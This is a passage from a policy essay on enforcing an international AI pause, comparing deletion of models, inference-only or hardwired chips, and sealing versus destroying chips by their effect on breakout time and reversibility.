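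According to the essay, published models are six to eight months behind the best private ones, which are one to two years from full self-improvement at the present pace. After a complete deletion, a violator could start from the published models and would be 18 to 32 months from the danger level. Eighteen months is short of the two-year target, so chip limits would have to provide the rest of the delay, since a violator with fewer chips than today's leading companies would need longer.

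The gain from deletion also shrinks while governments negotiate. If publication continued at the same pace, anyone could download models as good as the deleted ones within about eight months. Deletion would achieve almost nothing unless an agreement first stopped the release of better models.

Better algorithms are a bigger threat to the target. A rough formula for breakout time is

B = R + C / (n × v),

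where R is the reconstruction time, C is the computing still needed, n is the number of chips and v is the useful speed of each. Suppose a violator has its chips ready, so R is zero, and needs three years of computing. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, the three years would become one year after the first year of the agreement and four months after the second.

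A ban on research could slow this decline but might not prevent a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A discovery of that size would reduce three years to five months. Under the September proposal, the authorities would respond by lowering the permitted level of AI and deleting more models, which would work only if they learned about the discovery before a violator used it.

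Better algorithms have less effect on reconstruction time. If the violator also had to spend four months building halls, its breakout time after two years would be eight months instead of four. Better algorithms would let it use a smaller cluster that is quicker to build and easier to hide, but it would still need chips. An agreement meant to last for years therefore gains more from moving or destroying chips than one meant to last for months.

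### Chips that can run models but can't train them

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would remove the hardware for training while keeping AI services. Factories would switch from chips that can train models to inference-only chips, and owners would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told the science magazine Nautilus that the pause might last ten years and that they had studied only a version in which both the United States and China took part.

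An inference-only chip would restrict operations that training needs, and it could also be limited to running approved models. Co-author David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues that such chips couldn't advance AI even if someone stole, seized or smuggled them. An army that captured them would still have to find old chips or make new ones. Rebuilding would take about as long as if the authorities had destroyed the chips, but the public could keep using chatbots.

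The training restriction is harder to build than it sounds. The backward pass, which only training uses, consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass, so a designer can't block training just by leaving out its arithmetic. Researchers have also fine-tuned language models using forward passes alone, though this is far less efficient. A chip that can load any set of weights might therefore still be useful for some training.

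The most secure version has the model built into the silicon. The Toronto company Taalas already makes such a chip, the HC1. It contains the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights, and generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, according to the article *Hardwired*. Nobody can load a different model onto it. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 such chips.

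Even the HC1 allows some changes, because part of its memory can hold LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter the model's behaviour. Someone could train an adapter on other hardware and use it to give an approved model a forbidden skill. A treaty version of the HC1 would have to leave out this memory or accept only adapters that the authorities had signed.

Chips with a fixed, built-in model haven't sold well because developers replace their best models so often. Professors writing in Mint expect these chips to become more attractive during a pause, when no better model would be on the way. But if testers found a dangerous flaw in a built-in model, owners might have to replace the chips.

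### The years before the old chips are gone

Replacing the old chips would take about two and a half to five years if inference-only chips took as long to develop as a secure FLOP meter might (18 months to four years) and factories then needed 13 months to match today's stock. During that time, a quarter to half of the ten-year pause, the agreement would rely on monitoring or guarding the old chips.

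It would also rely on finding the chips. Krueger says that governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian argues that companies report expensive equipment to the tax authorities because they would otherwise lose large deductions. This is persuasive for ordinary American companies, but not for smugglers or for a government that wants a secret reserve.

The plan can tolerate a small gap because it is aimed mainly at models beyond today's frontier. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If 0.1% of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, a violator with all 50,000 would need at least eight to 12 months to repeat the run, and probably much longer because the chips OpenAI used are faster than H100s. The same 50,000 would exceed the MIRI draft's limit in about 14 hours. The hardwired pause therefore suits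 a high limit much better than a low one, at least until better algorithms make a small hidden cluster more powerful.

### What a model can do without more training

Inference-only chips would still allow AI to become more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a developer can improve a model's capabilities by using more compute when it answers. The model might reason for longer, try a problem many times, or work with tools and other copies of itself. Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can match frontier models on some tasks this way. A country with millions of inference-only chips could do a great deal of this without training anything.

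Some of that work could be AI research. Holliday notes that a model running on these chips couldn't train its successor on them. But it could invent a better training method, which someone with a hidden stock of old chips could then use. If the approved models were good enough at AI research, the new chips would therefore need limits on what people use them for.

*The Closing Window* notes that if existing models were already dangerous, even small clusters would need controls on inference. A chip with a safe model built in would need no other controls to keep it from running dangerous models. Old chips would still need them, as would inference-only chips that accept any model.

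The professors in Mint also warn that inspectors would have to watch chip factories closely, and that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists if nobody was allowed to train a better model. They suggest that regulators limit these companies' market power and that scientists keep some training-capable chips in internationally supervised "preserves" for declared research.

Political support may be the hardest part, as Holliday himself says. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reported on 3 December that Chinese AI researchers were resisting American calls to slow down and wanted targeted safeguards instead. Without China's consent, the United States and its allies could restrict equipment supplies, but they couldn't make Chinese factories switch to the new chips.

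### Objections to irreversible destruction

Destruction causes the longest delay, but it is also the most expensive option and the hardest to correct. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that spending is committed for future years, so governments could cancel part of it before anyone built the machines. Owners and lenders would still lose huge sums, and they would fight a proposal to destroy chips harder than one to seal them.

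Governments may also change their minds. Finke expects an agreement to loosen in stages, raising the training limit each time the risk has fallen enough. States could do this with sealed chips by reopening one data hall at a time. If the chips had been destroyed, states would first have to rebuild, and the country that rebuilt fastest would gain a lead regardless of how safely it worked.

People disagree about whether a long halt is desirable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and he thinks companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. If Amodei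 is right about safety, destroying the chips would sacrifice great benefits for little gain. A long delay would be very valuable if Lifland is right, but sealing the chips could also provide it as long as the guards stayed in control.

Another objection to destroying chips is that it makes finding every hidden one more important. While the world has 50 million H100-equivalents in use, a state with 50,000 hidden ones has 0.1% of the total. If everyone else destroyed theirs, that state would have nearly all the world's AI computing power. The other states also couldn't respond to a violation by restarting their own research, as Gan assumes they would when modelling how long a pause can last. If the chips were sealed instead, the honest states would still have them to use again.

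States could compromise by removing parts that the chips can't run without and storing them in another country. A violator would then need months to replace the parts, instead of days to break seals on the chips. If the states later agreed to use the chips again, they could have the parts sent back.
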